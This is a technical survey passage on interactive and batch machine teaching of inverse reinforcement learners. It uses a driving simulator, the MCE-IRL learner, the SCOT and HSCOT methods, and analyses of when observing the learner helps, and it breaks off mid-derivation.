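# Interactive and iterative machine teaching of inverse reinforcement learners

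## The teacher, the learner and the teaching loop

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward function that explains observed behaviour. A reward function gives each situation a numerical score, and an ordinary reinforcement learner starts with these scores and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL suits tasks that people can perform but would struggle to specify. Few drivers could put a number on how bad driving on the grass verge is compared with a near miss with a pedestrian, but almost any of them can demonstrate acceptable driving.

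Most research on IRL tries to improve how the learner uses a fixed set of demonstrations, while the neighbouring field of machine teaching tries to find better examples for a fixed learner. Combining them means working out which demonstrations a teacher should show, and in what order, so that an inverse reinforcement learner picks up the task from as few as possible. A teacher can choose the whole set before the learner sees any of it (batch teaching) or choose each demonstration based on the learner's current state (adaptive teaching). In *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) argued for adaptive teaching with the example of a driving instructor who notices that a student cannot park in reverse and picks exercises to fix that. They also supplied a learner, a teaching protocol and a small driving simulator that later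 researchers have kept using.

### The driving task

Researchers usually describe a task of this kind as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a distribution over start states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average discounted total reward it collects.

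In the simulator of Kamalaruban and colleagues, each state is one cell of a road two lanes wide and ten cells long. The car starts at the bottom of the left lane and moves forward one cell at every step. The driver's three actions (left, straight and right) affect only which lane it is in. Steering left from the left lane, or right from the right lane, puts the car in either lane with probability one half. Nothing else on the road moves. There are nine types of road, and Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) give the fullest account of the first eight in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*.

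| Type | What is on the road |
|---|---|
| T0 | Very few cars |
| T1 | Heavy traffic, with a 0.25 probability of meeting a car |
| T2 | Stones in the right lane |
| T3 | Cars and stones, placed at random |
| T4 | Grass in the right lane |
| T5 | Cars and grass, placed at random |
| T6 | Grass in the right lane, and pedestrians |
| T7 | A high-occupancy lane on the right, and police at some spots |
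| T8 | A high-occupancy lane and police, under a reward that depends on the combination |

The main experiment uses five random roads of each type from T0 to T7. That makes 40 roads and 800 cells, with one start state per road.

Eight yes-or-no features describe a cell, and the reward is a weighted sum of them: R(s) = ⟨w, φ(s)⟩, where φ(s) lists the features of cell s and w lists the weights. No weight is positive, so a driver can only avoid penalties. The weights are −10 for a pedestrian in the cell, −5 for a car, −1 for a stone, −0.5 for grass, −1 for a high-occupancy lane and 0 for police. Two look-ahead features add −5 for a pedestrian in the next cell and −2 for a car there.

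The weight on the high-occupancy lane changes sign between experiments. Kamalaruban and colleagues switch it to +1 in a second experiment, with T8, and add a penalty of −5 for driving in that lane when police are present, so the reward is no longer linear in the features. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (Yengera, Devidze and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule to T7, while Zayanov and colleagues keep the +1 but treat police as neutral, which makes the reward linear again. The T7 reward therefore discourages driving in this lane in the first experiment and does roughly the opposite in the later papers, so results on T7 can't be compared directly across them.

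One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. The feature counts of a trajectory ξ are the discounted totals of each feature along it:

μ(ξ) = Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)

For a policy, μ means the expected value of the same sum. Suppose grass covers the whole right lane of a T4 road and the discount factor is 0.99, the value Zayanov and colleagues chose. A driver who moves onto the grass at once and stays there passes over nine grassy cells and has a grass count of 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹, or about 8.56. A driver who stays in the left lane has a count of zero. Because the reward is linear, the total reward of any way of driving is the inner product of the weights and the feature counts, ⟨w, μ⟩. Two drivers with the same feature counts therefore earn the same reward, whatever the weights are.

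### Why many rewards fit the same driving

An agent's behaviour does not determine its reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify three causes. First, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the best behaviour, so rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and of 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 for the same four states create the same incentives. The third and most troublesome cause is that two rewards can differ in substance and still both account for everything the agent did in the environment where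 it was observed.

The driving task illustrates this. An optimal driver on T4 keeps to the left lane whether the weight on grass is −0.5 or −50, and a learner who has seen only T0 to T3 has no evidence about grass. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many differences between candidate rewards change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reach. This can help a teacher, because the choice of road determines which differences the demonstrations reveal.

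Another, subtler ambiguity is that adding γΥ(s′) − Υ(s) to the reward of each move, where Υ is any function of the state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Researchers call this potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by listing all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies in a given task.

Nor does it help much to watch an agent who acts partly at random, even though the frequencies of its mistakes carry extra information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents with a softmax policy, in which better actions are more likely but no action has probability zero. They assumed that the observer knows this policy perfectly. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, they proved, exactly one reward produces the observed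 policy and has v as its value function. With the randomness parameter set to 1, that reward is

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

The observer can choose any v, so one number per state is undetermined. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 800 cells and three actions, an unrestricted reward has 2,400 entries. The policy gives two independent probabilities per cell, or 1,600 in total, which leaves 800 entries free. Restricting the reward to eight feature weights removes most of that freedom, but it doesn't provide evidence about features the learner has never encountered.

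Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform well without resolving the ambiguity. They assumed that the reward is linear in known features. Under this assumption, a learner that matches the expert's feature counts performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. Many policies may match those counts, however, so the learner still needs a rule for choosing among them.

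### The learner

Most of this literature uses maximum causal entropy, which selects the most random policy among those whose feature counts match the demonstrations. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) calls the result the least biased explanation of the data. "Causal" means that the entropy, or randomness, of each action is conditioned only on what the agent could know when it acted. Gleave and Toyer explain that when outcomes are partly random, a learner that maximised the entropy of whole trajectories would also count the environment's randomness towards its objective, and so would lean towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In the driving task, it would lean towards steering off the edge of the road.

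Gleave and Toyer derive the learner from this principle. They treat the matching of feature counts as a constraint and attach a multiplier to each feature. The multipliers turn out to behave like the weights of a reward function. Write λ for these weights, to keep the learner's estimate apart from the teacher's w. The learner's reward is R_λ(s) = ⟨λ, φ(s)⟩, and the learner plans with the soft Bellman equations:

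Q(s,a) = R_λ(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) is the long-run worth of taking action a in state s: the reward here plus the discounted worth of wherever the action leads. V(s) is the worth of being in s. An ordinary planner would set V(s) to the largest of the Q values. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a softened maximum, which sits close to the largest Q when one action is far ahead and rises above it when several are nearly as good. On a road of ten cells the learner can solve the equations backwards from the far end. The policy then follows:

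π_λ(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

This is a softmax over long-run reward. If one action's Q value is 1 higher than another's, the learner takes it about 2.7 times as often.

Learning consists of adjusting λ. In the standard version the learner holds a whole set of demonstrations and keeps adjusting until its feature counts match theirs. Kamalaruban and colleagues use a sequential learner, which makes a single adjustment after each demonstration and does not keep earlier ones. Suppose that the demonstration ξ starts in state s₀. The learner works out the feature counts that it would itself expect from s₀, compares them with those of the demonstration, and moves its weights by a step of size η:

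λ ← λ − η (μ(π_λ, s₀) − μ(ξ))

If the resulting vector exceeds a fixed maximum length, the learner shrinks it to that length. This is the MCE-IRL learner, where MCE stands for maximum causal entropy. Yengera and colleagues call theirs MaxEnt-IRL.

If the learner expects to drive over more grass than the teacher did, the bracket in the update is positive for grass. The weight on grass then goes down, and the learner's next plan avoids grass a little more. A feature that the learner visits less often than the teacher gains weight, and if the counts agree, the weight does not change. The update is also a gradient step that makes the teacher's demonstration more probable under the learner's policy, with later actions counting for less.

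Suppose a learner on the T4 road starts with every weight at zero. All three actions look equally good, so it picks each a third of the time and spends half its steps after the first on the grass, for an expected grass count of 4.28. The teacher's demonstration stays in the left lane, so its grass count is zero. With a step size of 0.1, chosen here for round figures, the weight on grass falls from 0 to −0.43. The learner then plans again and lands on the grass in 43% of steps. A second demonstration on the same road lowers the weight to about −0.80.

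That is already well past the teacher's own weight of −0.5, as expected, because the two choose actions differently. The teacher acts optimally, so even a slightly negative weight keeps it off the grass entirely. The learner acts by softmax, so with a weight of −0.5 it would still be on the grass 42% of the time, and with −5 about one step in 22. Kamalaruban and colleagues note for this reason that giving the learner the true weights might not produce good enough driving. A teacher should instead aim for a target parameter λ*, meaning weights whose softmax policy performs nearly as well as the teacher's policy. On this one road, the updates would keep lowering the grass weight forever, because a softmax driver always has some chance of driving on grass and the teacher never does. The cap on the length of λ keeps the weight finite.

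The papers differ in two details that don't change the idea. Kamalaruban and colleagues multiply all feature counts by 1 − γ, while the later papers omit this factor, which the step size can absorb. For nonlinear rewards, the learner replaces each feature in the update with the rate at which the reward changes as the corresponding parameter changes.

### The loop and its rules

The teacher knows the whole MDP, including the true reward, and computes an optimal policy from it. The learner knows everything except the reward. The two then repeat three steps:

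1. The teacher observes the learner's current policy, or an estimate of it.
2. The teacher shows the learner one demonstration.
3. The learner updates its weights and its policy.

Teachers vary greatly in how much they see of the learner in the first step. An omniscient teacher knows the learner's features, update rule, step size and current weights, so it can compute in advance how each possible demonstration would change those weights. A blackbox teacher does not know the update rule and may have only a rough estimate of the learner's policy from testing the learner. The usual baseline is an agnostic teacher, which ignores the learner and picks demonstrations at random.

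To make a demonstration, the teacher picks a start state and follows its own policy from there. In the driving task, each start state is one of 40 roads, and the teacher has most of its influence through this choice. Kamalaruban and colleagues begin their main experiment with a learner who has already trained on T0 to T3 and so knows how to avoid cars and stones. The learner still has to learn to keep off the grass, keep a distance from pedestrians, and stay out of the high-occupancy lane. Half of the roads belong to types it has already practised, so an agnostic teacher will spend about half of its demonstrations on them.

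Kamalaruban and colleagues define successful teaching in two ways. The first requires a small gap in expected reward, |ν^E − ν^L| ≤ ε, where ν^E and ν^L are the values of the teacher's and the learner's policies under the true reward and ε is a preset tolerance. The second requires similar behaviour, measured by how often, with discounting, each policy visits each state and takes each action there. The total variation distance between the two resulting distributions must be at most ε.

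Closeness in behaviour is a stricter requirement than closeness in reward. If two policies have nearly the same visiting patterns, their rewards must also be close, although the bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. But policies with similar rewards can behave differently. On an empty T0 road, for example, a driver who keeps left and one who keeps right earn exactly the same reward but behave quite differently. Yengera et al. and Zayanov et al. both use only the reward gap.

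Neither measure requires the learner to end up with the teacher's reward, which is sensible given the ambiguity of IRL. But Cao and colleagues point out that predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment requires the specific reward, not just one that reproduces the old behaviour. A learner's success on these 40 roads therefore does not show that it can drive on others.

Teaching effort is measured by the number of demonstrations that the teacher needs to reach the goal. This measure excludes computation, and its unit is not quite uniform. In Yengera and colleagues' experiments with the MaxEnt-IRL learner, for instance, in a single step of the loop the teacher picks a start state and provides every demonstration that begins there.

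One restriction makes the problem worth studying: the teacher may send only trajectories that its own policy can produce. If the teacher could send the reward itself, there would be nothing left to infer. Arbitrary data would be almost as bad. An omniscient teacher could take the learner's update rule, solve it backwards, and send the feature counts

μ = μ(π_λ, s₀) − (λ − λ*)/η

Substituting this into the update cancels everything except λ*, so the learner would reach λ* in a single step. But it may be impossible for any driver to produce such counts. For the blank learner on the T4 road, a jump straight to a grass weight of −5 would require a grass count of about −45.7, and counts can't be negative. A jump to −0.4 would require a count of 0.28, which a careless driver could roughly produce by clipping the verge on some runs. The teacher's policy never clips the verge, so it can't produce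 that count either.

The teacher can only choose among honest demonstrations. It picks the road and, if chance can lead to different trajectories from the same start, may also pick which of its own to show. Each demonstration moves the learner's weights, but seldom exactly towards λ*. Kamalaruban and colleagues use "richness" to mean how close the available demonstrations can come to moving the weights straight towards λ*, and their guarantee of fast teaching depends on it.

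## Fixed teaching sets and teaching that adapts

A teacher who may only show honest demonstrations still has to choose which to show. In batch teaching, the teacher chooses the whole set before the learner sees any of it. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) introduced the first batch method for tasks that involve a series of decisions, and later batch methods build on it.

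### Cutting down the space of rewards

The method starts from what a single action reveals. If an optimal driver takes action a in state s, then a must be worth at least as much there as any alternative b. With a linear reward, this means that

⟨w, μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)⟩ ≥ 0 for every action b

where μ(s,a) stands for the feature counts that the teacher expects after taking a in s and following its own policy from then on. Geometrically, each inequality is a half-space. It places a flat boundary through the origin of the space of weights, and the true weights must lie on one side of it.

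On a T4 road, which has grass in the right lane, the teacher goes straight in the left lane when it could have steered onto the grass and come back a step later. The alternative adds one cell of grass, discounted to 0.99, so the teacher's choice implies −0.99 × w_grass ≥ 0, and the weight on grass can't be positive. On a T5 road, which has both cars and grass, a driver might move onto the grass to avoid a car directly ahead. If the rest of the road is clear, this shows that w_grass ≥ w_car. Demonstrations therefore give information about the signs of the weights and the trade-offs between them, but not about their absolute size.

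Cakmak and Lopes assume that each weight lies between two fixed limits, so the possible rewards fill a cube. They pool the inequalities from every demonstration and treat the share of the cube that satisfies all of them as the learner's remaining uncertainty. To estimate this share, they draw weight vectors at random and count how many satisfy every inequality. The first T4 demonstration halves the volume, and a second removes nothing because it repeats the same inequality.

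The teacher builds its set greedily, each time adding the demonstration that removes the most volume. A demonstration never removes more volume when added later than when added at the start, so a standard theorem about diminishing returns applies. It guarantees that the greedy set removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the volume that the best set of the same size could remove.

In the tests, an agent had to cross a map to reach a goal. The most useful demonstrations started where the choice between two routes was close. For example, when one type of terrain carried a larger penalty than another, the method picked the starting point where the extra length of the detour almost outweighed the penalty it avoided. A single demonstration from there was enough. An IRL agent given optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to perform similarly on two of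 the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

### From volume to set cover

Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a small remaining volume of rewards may include some that lead to bad policies, so the user has to tune the stopping threshold for every task. Volume is also hard to measure, because exact calculation is intractable in general and random sampling becomes unreliable when there are many features.

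Ties cause a more basic failure. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the two inequalities combine into an equation that confines the weights to a flat slice of the cube. The slice has zero volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty, even though the slice may contain a wide range of rewards.

Brown and Niekum replace volume with a list of facts to get across. The behavioural equivalence class of a policy is the set of all weight vectors under which that policy is optimal. It is an intersection of half-spaces, so a teacher can try to demonstrate exactly the half-spaces that define it. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), works as follows:

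1. Compute an optimal policy for the true reward, and the expected feature counts of each action under it.
2. List the half-spaces that this policy implies, and use linear programming to drop the redundant ones.
3. Generate candidate demonstrations from every start state, and record which half-spaces each one covers.
4. Add the candidate that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

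The teacher needs to solve for an optimal policy only once and never has to run the learner. A comparison used 20 random grid worlds with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, and the volume method ran with three different numbers of random samples.

| Method | Demonstrations chosen | Loss in reward | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 s |
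| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 s |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 s |

The volume method appears to need fewer demonstrations only because it stops too early. Ties explain part of this, but in another test, with a teacher that always broke ties the same way, the method still chose too few demonstrations when there were ten or more features.

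Brown and Niekum prove that SCOT always terminates, and describe it as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the best teaching set for three families of IRL learner: Bayesian, maximum likelihood and policy matching. This factor is easy to misread because, for greedy selection, it normally describes coverage, meaning the first k choices cover at least 63% of what the best k could. The usual guarantee on the size of a finished cover is weaker, since the greedy set can be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items to be covered.

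Whether the loss is near zero also depends on how the learner uses its reward. Any non-constant reward in the equivalence class is enough if the learner then acts optimally. The MCE-IRL learner chooses actions by softmax, so it can still spend much of its time on the grass with a reward inside the class, such as a grass weight of −0.5 on the T4 road.

### Several environments and kinds of feedback

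Covering every half-space in one environment may still leave the learner unprepared for another. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this that holds even with unlimited feedback. They compare the differences in feature counts that pairs of trajectories can produce in each environment. If the second environment allows a difference in a new direction, some wrong reward fits everything the teacher could show in the first environment but fails in the second. They construct such a reward by adding to the true weights a vector at right angles to every difference available in the first environment. This changes no comparison there, but a large enough addition reverses one in the second.

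The learner can't learn about grass from roads T0 to T3, but this is a simple case because all 40 roads belong to one MDP, so the teacher can choose another road. The problem is harder for a robot that has to work in many different buildings, because the teacher must also choose which building to teach in.

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to this case with Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It first picks environments greedily until their combined half-spaces cover everything that any training environment could reveal, then picks individual pieces of feedback within them. Besides giving demonstrations, the teacher can say which of two trajectories is better, correct a trajectory the agent has produced, or stop the agent partway through. If the teacher never makes mistakes, all four kinds of feedback reduce to inequalities of the same form as before.

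The best kind of feedback depends on the query budget. In a small grid world with two features, demonstrations left the least uncertainty at every budget from 1 to 20 queries, because each one compares the chosen action with all the alternatives in every state it visits. Pairwise comparisons of trajectories caught up only at about 15 queries. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrow down the rewards the most, because they can rank two bad trajectories, which demonstrations of optimal behaviour never do.

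The main tests measured regret, the reward lost by following the learned policy instead of the best one, averaged over environments not used for teaching. The researchers used two families of 50 environments, held out ten of the 50 each time, and repeated the tests with ten random seeds. In the first family, simple 6×6 grids, HSCOT reached zero regret on the held-out environments with all four kinds of feedback. In the second, where the agent must reach a goal without touching lava, regret was close to zero. A baseline that chose the same amount of feedback at random did clearly worse in both families.

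Emergency stops were the least effective kind of feedback. In maps of all 50 lava environments, the average regret was 0.188 with stops and zero to three decimal places with each of the other kinds. HSCOT also needed an average of 12 lava environments with stops, compared with 5.5 with demonstrations.

HSCOT covered every available half-space in these tests because it runs until it has done so. With corrections in the lava worlds, it used 6.9 environments on average and the random baseline used 7.0, so its advantage there can hardly come from using fewer environments and must come from choosing better environments and feedback. The tests used deterministic environments and error-free feedback, and no teacher watched the learner.

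### Sets, planned sequences and adaptive teaching

The methods so far assume that the learner keeps every inequality it has received. Such a learner ends up with the same set of possible rewards whatever the order of the demonstrations, and gains nothing from seeing one twice. Zayanov and colleagues note that neither of the two original batch methods specifies an order, which could matter a great deal if the learner can't process the whole set at once.

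The sequential MCE-IRL learner benefits from repetition. On the T4 road, a second identical demonstration lowers its grass weight almost as much as the first. A set-cover teacher such as SCOT would leave out the second demonstration because the first already covered the half-space. SCOT's guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to sequential learners, although researchers have used SCOT as a baseline for teaching them.

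The contrast between "fixed" and "adaptive" teaching tends not to distinguish three forms that teaching can take. A teaching set is a collection of demonstrations with no order and no reason to repeat any of them. A planned sequence has an order and may contain repeats, but the teacher writes all of it before the lesson starts. In adaptive teaching, the teacher looks at the learner before choosing each demonstration. Kamalaruban and colleagues rightly criticise the batch methods for being unable to adjust to the learner's progress, but a planned sequence can't adjust either, and it can still suit a sequential learner very well.

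If an adaptive teacher with a detailed model of a sequential learner outperforms SCOT in an experiment, the advantage may come from its model, from repeating demonstrations, from putting them in a helpful order, or from observing the learner. Isolating the effect of observation would require comparing the adaptive teacher with one that has the same model but plans its sequence in advance.

### Why an omniscient teacher need not watch

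In earlier work, Weiyang Liu and colleagues studied how to teach learners that update by gradient steps. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) argues that if such a learner's update is completely deterministic and the teacher knows where the learner starts, a teacher who never observes the learner will behave exactly like one who observes it every time.

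The argument applies unchanged to the MCE-IRL learner, because its update is deterministic once the teacher has chosen the demonstration. The learner calculates its own expected feature counts from its model of the road, so they do not depend on the outcome of a practice drive. An omniscient teacher knows the first λ, so it can calculate the second, use that to choose the next demonstration, calculate the third λ, and so on to the end of the lesson. It therefore gains no new information from observing the learner.

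Randomness in the environment changes this only slightly. If the teacher picks a start state but can't control which trajectory follows, it can't write down the full sequence in advance. But it sees its own demonstrations and can update its simulation from them, so it still doesn't need to observe the learner.

The omniscient teacher of Kamalaruban and colleagues is thus interactive only in form, because observing the learner at every step gives it no new information. Its advantage over an agnostic teacher comes from its knowledge of the learner and good planning. Observation can help only when the teacher lacks information about where the learner starts, how it updates, or how randomness has affected it during teaching.

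### Ten lanes

A small example shows how much this can help. There are ten practice lanes, and a single demonstration in each teaches the learner a different feature. The learner never forgets, and it finishes when it knows all ten features.

If the learner starts out knowing nothing, batch and adaptive teachers both need 10 demonstrations, because there are ten things to teach and each demonstration can teach only one. A random teacher repeats lanes it has already used, so it needs 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 demonstrations on average. An experiment that compared only the adaptive and random teachers would show a nearly threefold advantage for the adaptive teacher, even though none of it came from observing the learner.

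Now suppose the learner already knows nine of the features, and only the adaptive teacher can see which. The adaptive teacher then needs one demonstration, while a batch teacher still needs all 10 to be certain, because any feature could be the missing one.

| Features already known | Adaptive teacher | Safe batch | Random teacher, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 22.8 |
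| 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The batch teacher would also have needed just one demonstration if it had been told which nine features the learner knew. The number of demonstrations therefore depends on whether the teacher has this information, and watching the learner is one way to get it.

The main driving experiment of Kamalaruban and colleagues resembles the middle row, because their learner has already trained on four of the eight road types. If one demonstration were enough for each type, an adaptive teacher would need 4, a safe batch 8 and a random teacher about 17. Real lessons are less simple because road types share features and a sequential learner needs repetition. Still, the count suggests that the gap between an adaptive and a random teacher could greatly overstate the benefit of watching the learner.

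When demonstrations sometimes fail, a teacher benefits from observing the learner even if the starting point is known. If each demonstration works only 90% of the time for the earlier learner who knows nothing, an adaptive teacher repeats the ones that fail and needs about 11 demonstrations on average. A batch teacher who wants to be 99% sure that the learner has picked up all ten features must show every lane three times, for a total of 30.

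### When the learner's next move is unpredictable

Chen and colleagues worked out conditions under which it helps a teacher to watch the learner, for a type of learner much simpler than an inverse reinforcement learner. In their classification setting, the learner has to find a rule that labels each example as positive or negative. It remembers every example and always holds a rule consistent with all of them. Learners differ in how they pick among the consistent rules.

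In two standard models from earlier research, the best adaptive teacher provably needs exactly as many examples as the best non-adaptive one. In the first model, the learner may pick any rule consistent with the examples, so the teacher has to eliminate every rule except the target. In the second, the learner has a fixed ranking of rules, so the teacher has to eliminate every other rule that ranks as high as the target or higher. In both models, the rules to eliminate are the same whichever rule the learner currently holds, so knowing that rule doesn't help the teacher.

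The paper then proposes a learner with local preferences, which moves to a consistent rule close to its current one. In one test problem, the target is one or two rectangles on a grid, and each example reveals whether a cell lies inside the target. The learner prefers to keep the same number of rectangles and move as few edges as possible. Teaching is difficult when the learner's current rule has two rectangles but the target has only one. A non-adaptive teacher may have to show every cell that the learner wrongly includes before the learner gives up the extra rectangle. An adaptive teacher can see what remains of that rectangle after each example and choose the next example from inside it.

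An adaptive teacher can need far fewer examples than a fixed one. If the learner's initial guess contains n cells, the ratio of the number of examples the fixed teacher needs to the number the adaptive teacher needs grows at least as fast as n/log n. In a second problem, the learner searches a square lattice for a target point, and the teacher can only reveal that particular points are wrong. The number of examples the adaptive teacher saves here grows at least in proportion to the side length of the lattice.

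Adaptivity can help in this setting only if the learner's preferences are local and have ties, so that the learner could move to any of several rules. Without ties, the teacher could predict every move by simulating the learner. Preferences must be local because otherwise the learner's current position would not affect what it should see next.

In simulations on a 15×15 grid, the adaptive teacher consistently outperformed two non-adaptive teachers, but the gap was large only when the learner had to go from two rectangles to one. The adaptive teacher also did much better than a greedy set-cover teacher when the learner ignored its preferences 90% of the time and jumped to a random consistent rule. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study with people.

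The MCE-IRL learner meets only one of these conditions. Its next weights depend heavily on its current ones, so its position matters, but it has no ties to break. The teacher's uncertainty has to play the same role. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) studies teachers who know very little about the learner, again in classification. It proves better bounds for learners that move smoothly to nearby hypotheses than for learners whose choices are as unhelpful as possible.

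### When the teacher has the wrong model

An omniscient teacher is an idealisation, and real teachers will get some things wrong. *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners* (Melo, Guerra and Lopes, 2018) examines how much such errors affect teaching in perhaps the simplest case. The learner estimates a single number, the mean of a bell curve, so the result is about estimation, not IRL. The learner starts with a guess and some confidence in it. After each sample, it updates its estimate to a weighted average of the old estimate and the new value.

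A teacher who knows the learner's initial guess and confidence can teach the mean with one sample. Suppose the target is 1,000, the learner's guess is 800, and the learner gives its guess the same weight as one sample. The teacher sends 1,200, and the average is 1,000. An IRL teacher who could send arbitrary feature counts could reach λ* in one step by overshooting in the same way.

Now suppose that the learner's guess was really 600. The sample of 1,200 brings it to 900. The teacher thinks the learner has reached 1,000, so it sends 1,000 every time from then on to keep it there. The estimate rises to 933, then 950, then 960. After n samples the error is 200/(n + 1), so it is still almost 10 after 20 samples. Melo and colleagues show that the error also shrinks at a rate of 1/n if the teacher is wrong about the learner's confidence. If the teacher is wrong about the learner's algorithm, the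 learner again reaches the target only in the limit, instead of after one sample.

A teacher can correct most of the error by asking the learner for its current estimate. In the example, a teacher who asked after the first sample would hear 900 and send another sample of 1,200. The learner now gives its estimate twice the weight of the new sample, so its estimate becomes 1,000. The teacher doesn't need to find out which of its assumptions was wrong. In simulations with noisy answers, the teacher who asked needed four samples to reach the accuracy that the other teacher reached with 20, not counting the question it asked before every sample.

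Some of a teacher's mistakes about the learner are far more harmful than others. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020), which also studies classification, compares errors about what the learner knows at the start with errors about how fast it learns. The learner gives every possible rule a score. Whenever a rule mislabels an example, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random in proportion to the scores. The teacher plans a set of examples that should bring the learner's expected error down to a tolerance ε.

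Their first theorem covers a teacher who is wrong about the initial scores. If each of its estimates is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true score, the learner's final error is at most

ε (1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁)

If the estimates are off by up to 50% in either direction, the error is at most three times the tolerance. The teaching set is no larger than the one a perfectly informed teacher would need for a third of that tolerance.

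The second theorem shows that a teacher who is wrong about the learning rate has no such guarantee. However small the mistake, there are tasks in which the learner ends up with an error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing. There are also tasks in which the teaching set is at least as large as a perfectly informed teacher would need for a tolerance arbitrarily close to zero. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't imply that a typical task would go this badly.

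The difference arises because the initial scores enter the calculation once, while the learning rate enters again with every example. Suppose the true rate is 0.5 and the teacher wants to reduce a wrong rule to a thousandth of its initial score, which takes 10 examples that contradict the rule. A teacher who believes the rate is 0.9 stops after three, when the score has fallen only to an eighth of its initial value, while one who believes it is 0.1 gives 66.

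Devidze and colleagues tested their results on simulated learners that had to tell moths from butterflies, using 160 images. Teaching still worked well with errors of up to 80% in the initial scores. When the teacher overestimated the learning rate, the learner's error could be high, and when it underestimated the rate, the teaching set could become very large. A wrong learning rate distorts both which examples the teacher chooses and when it stops, and most of the harm came from stopping at the wrong time.

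This suggests a limited form of observation, in which the teacher plans its examples in advance and tests the learner only to decide when to stop. In the ten-lane example, a teacher who shows the lanes in random order and checks after each one whether the learner has finished would need 5.5 demonstrations on average to find the one missing feature. A teacher who can see what is missing would need only one, but 5.5 is still close to half the number in the safe batch.

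The simulation argument carries over to inverse reinforcement learners because it depends only on whether the teacher can predict the learner, though the numbers in these classification and estimation results don't. There is also reason to expect a similar difference between the two kinds of mistake. With a linear reward, the MCE-IRL learner's update is a gradient step on a convex function. If the steps are small enough, the weights of two learners who see the same demonstrations never move further apart, so a mistake about the initial weights doesn't grow. For example, suppose a teacher believes the grass weight is 0 when it is really −0.43. After one T4 demonstration with a step size of 0.1, it believes the weight is −0.43 when it is really −0.80, so the mistake has shrunk from 0.43 to 0.37.

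The error caused by assuming the wrong step size grows, at least at first. A teacher who assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.05 will be off by 0.21 after the first demonstration and 0.38 after the second. Observing the learner once would reveal the mistake.

However, Devidze and colleagues warn that working out a learner's model during the lesson can take so many examples that the theoretical benefits of adapting might be lost in practice, so they study teachers who plan in advance. In the driving task, a teacher who can't see the learner's policy directly has to estimate it by watching the learner drive. Each estimate of the whole policy would take at least 40 drives, one per road.

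## How an omniscient teacher picks the next demonstration

In each round, an omniscient teacher shows the example that will bring the learner's weights closest to the target. Liu, Dai and colleagues developed this rule for regression and classification in *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), and Kamalaruban and colleagues later applied it to demonstrations. The learner in the 2017 paper is a linear model that takes one gradient step per example. Ordinary training presents examples in random order, so a random teacher is the natural baseline.

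### Difficulty and usefulness

Let λ_t be the learner's weights at round t and λ* the target. Each example has a gradient g, the direction in which the learner's error on that example rises fastest. The learner steps the opposite way, so λ_{t+1} = λ_t − ηg. Expanding the squared distance to the target after this step gives

‖λ_{t+1} − λ*‖² = ‖λ_t − λ*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩

The first term on the right is the same for every example, so the teacher only has to find the example with the lowest score:

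η²‖g‖² − 2η⟨λ_t − λ*, g⟩

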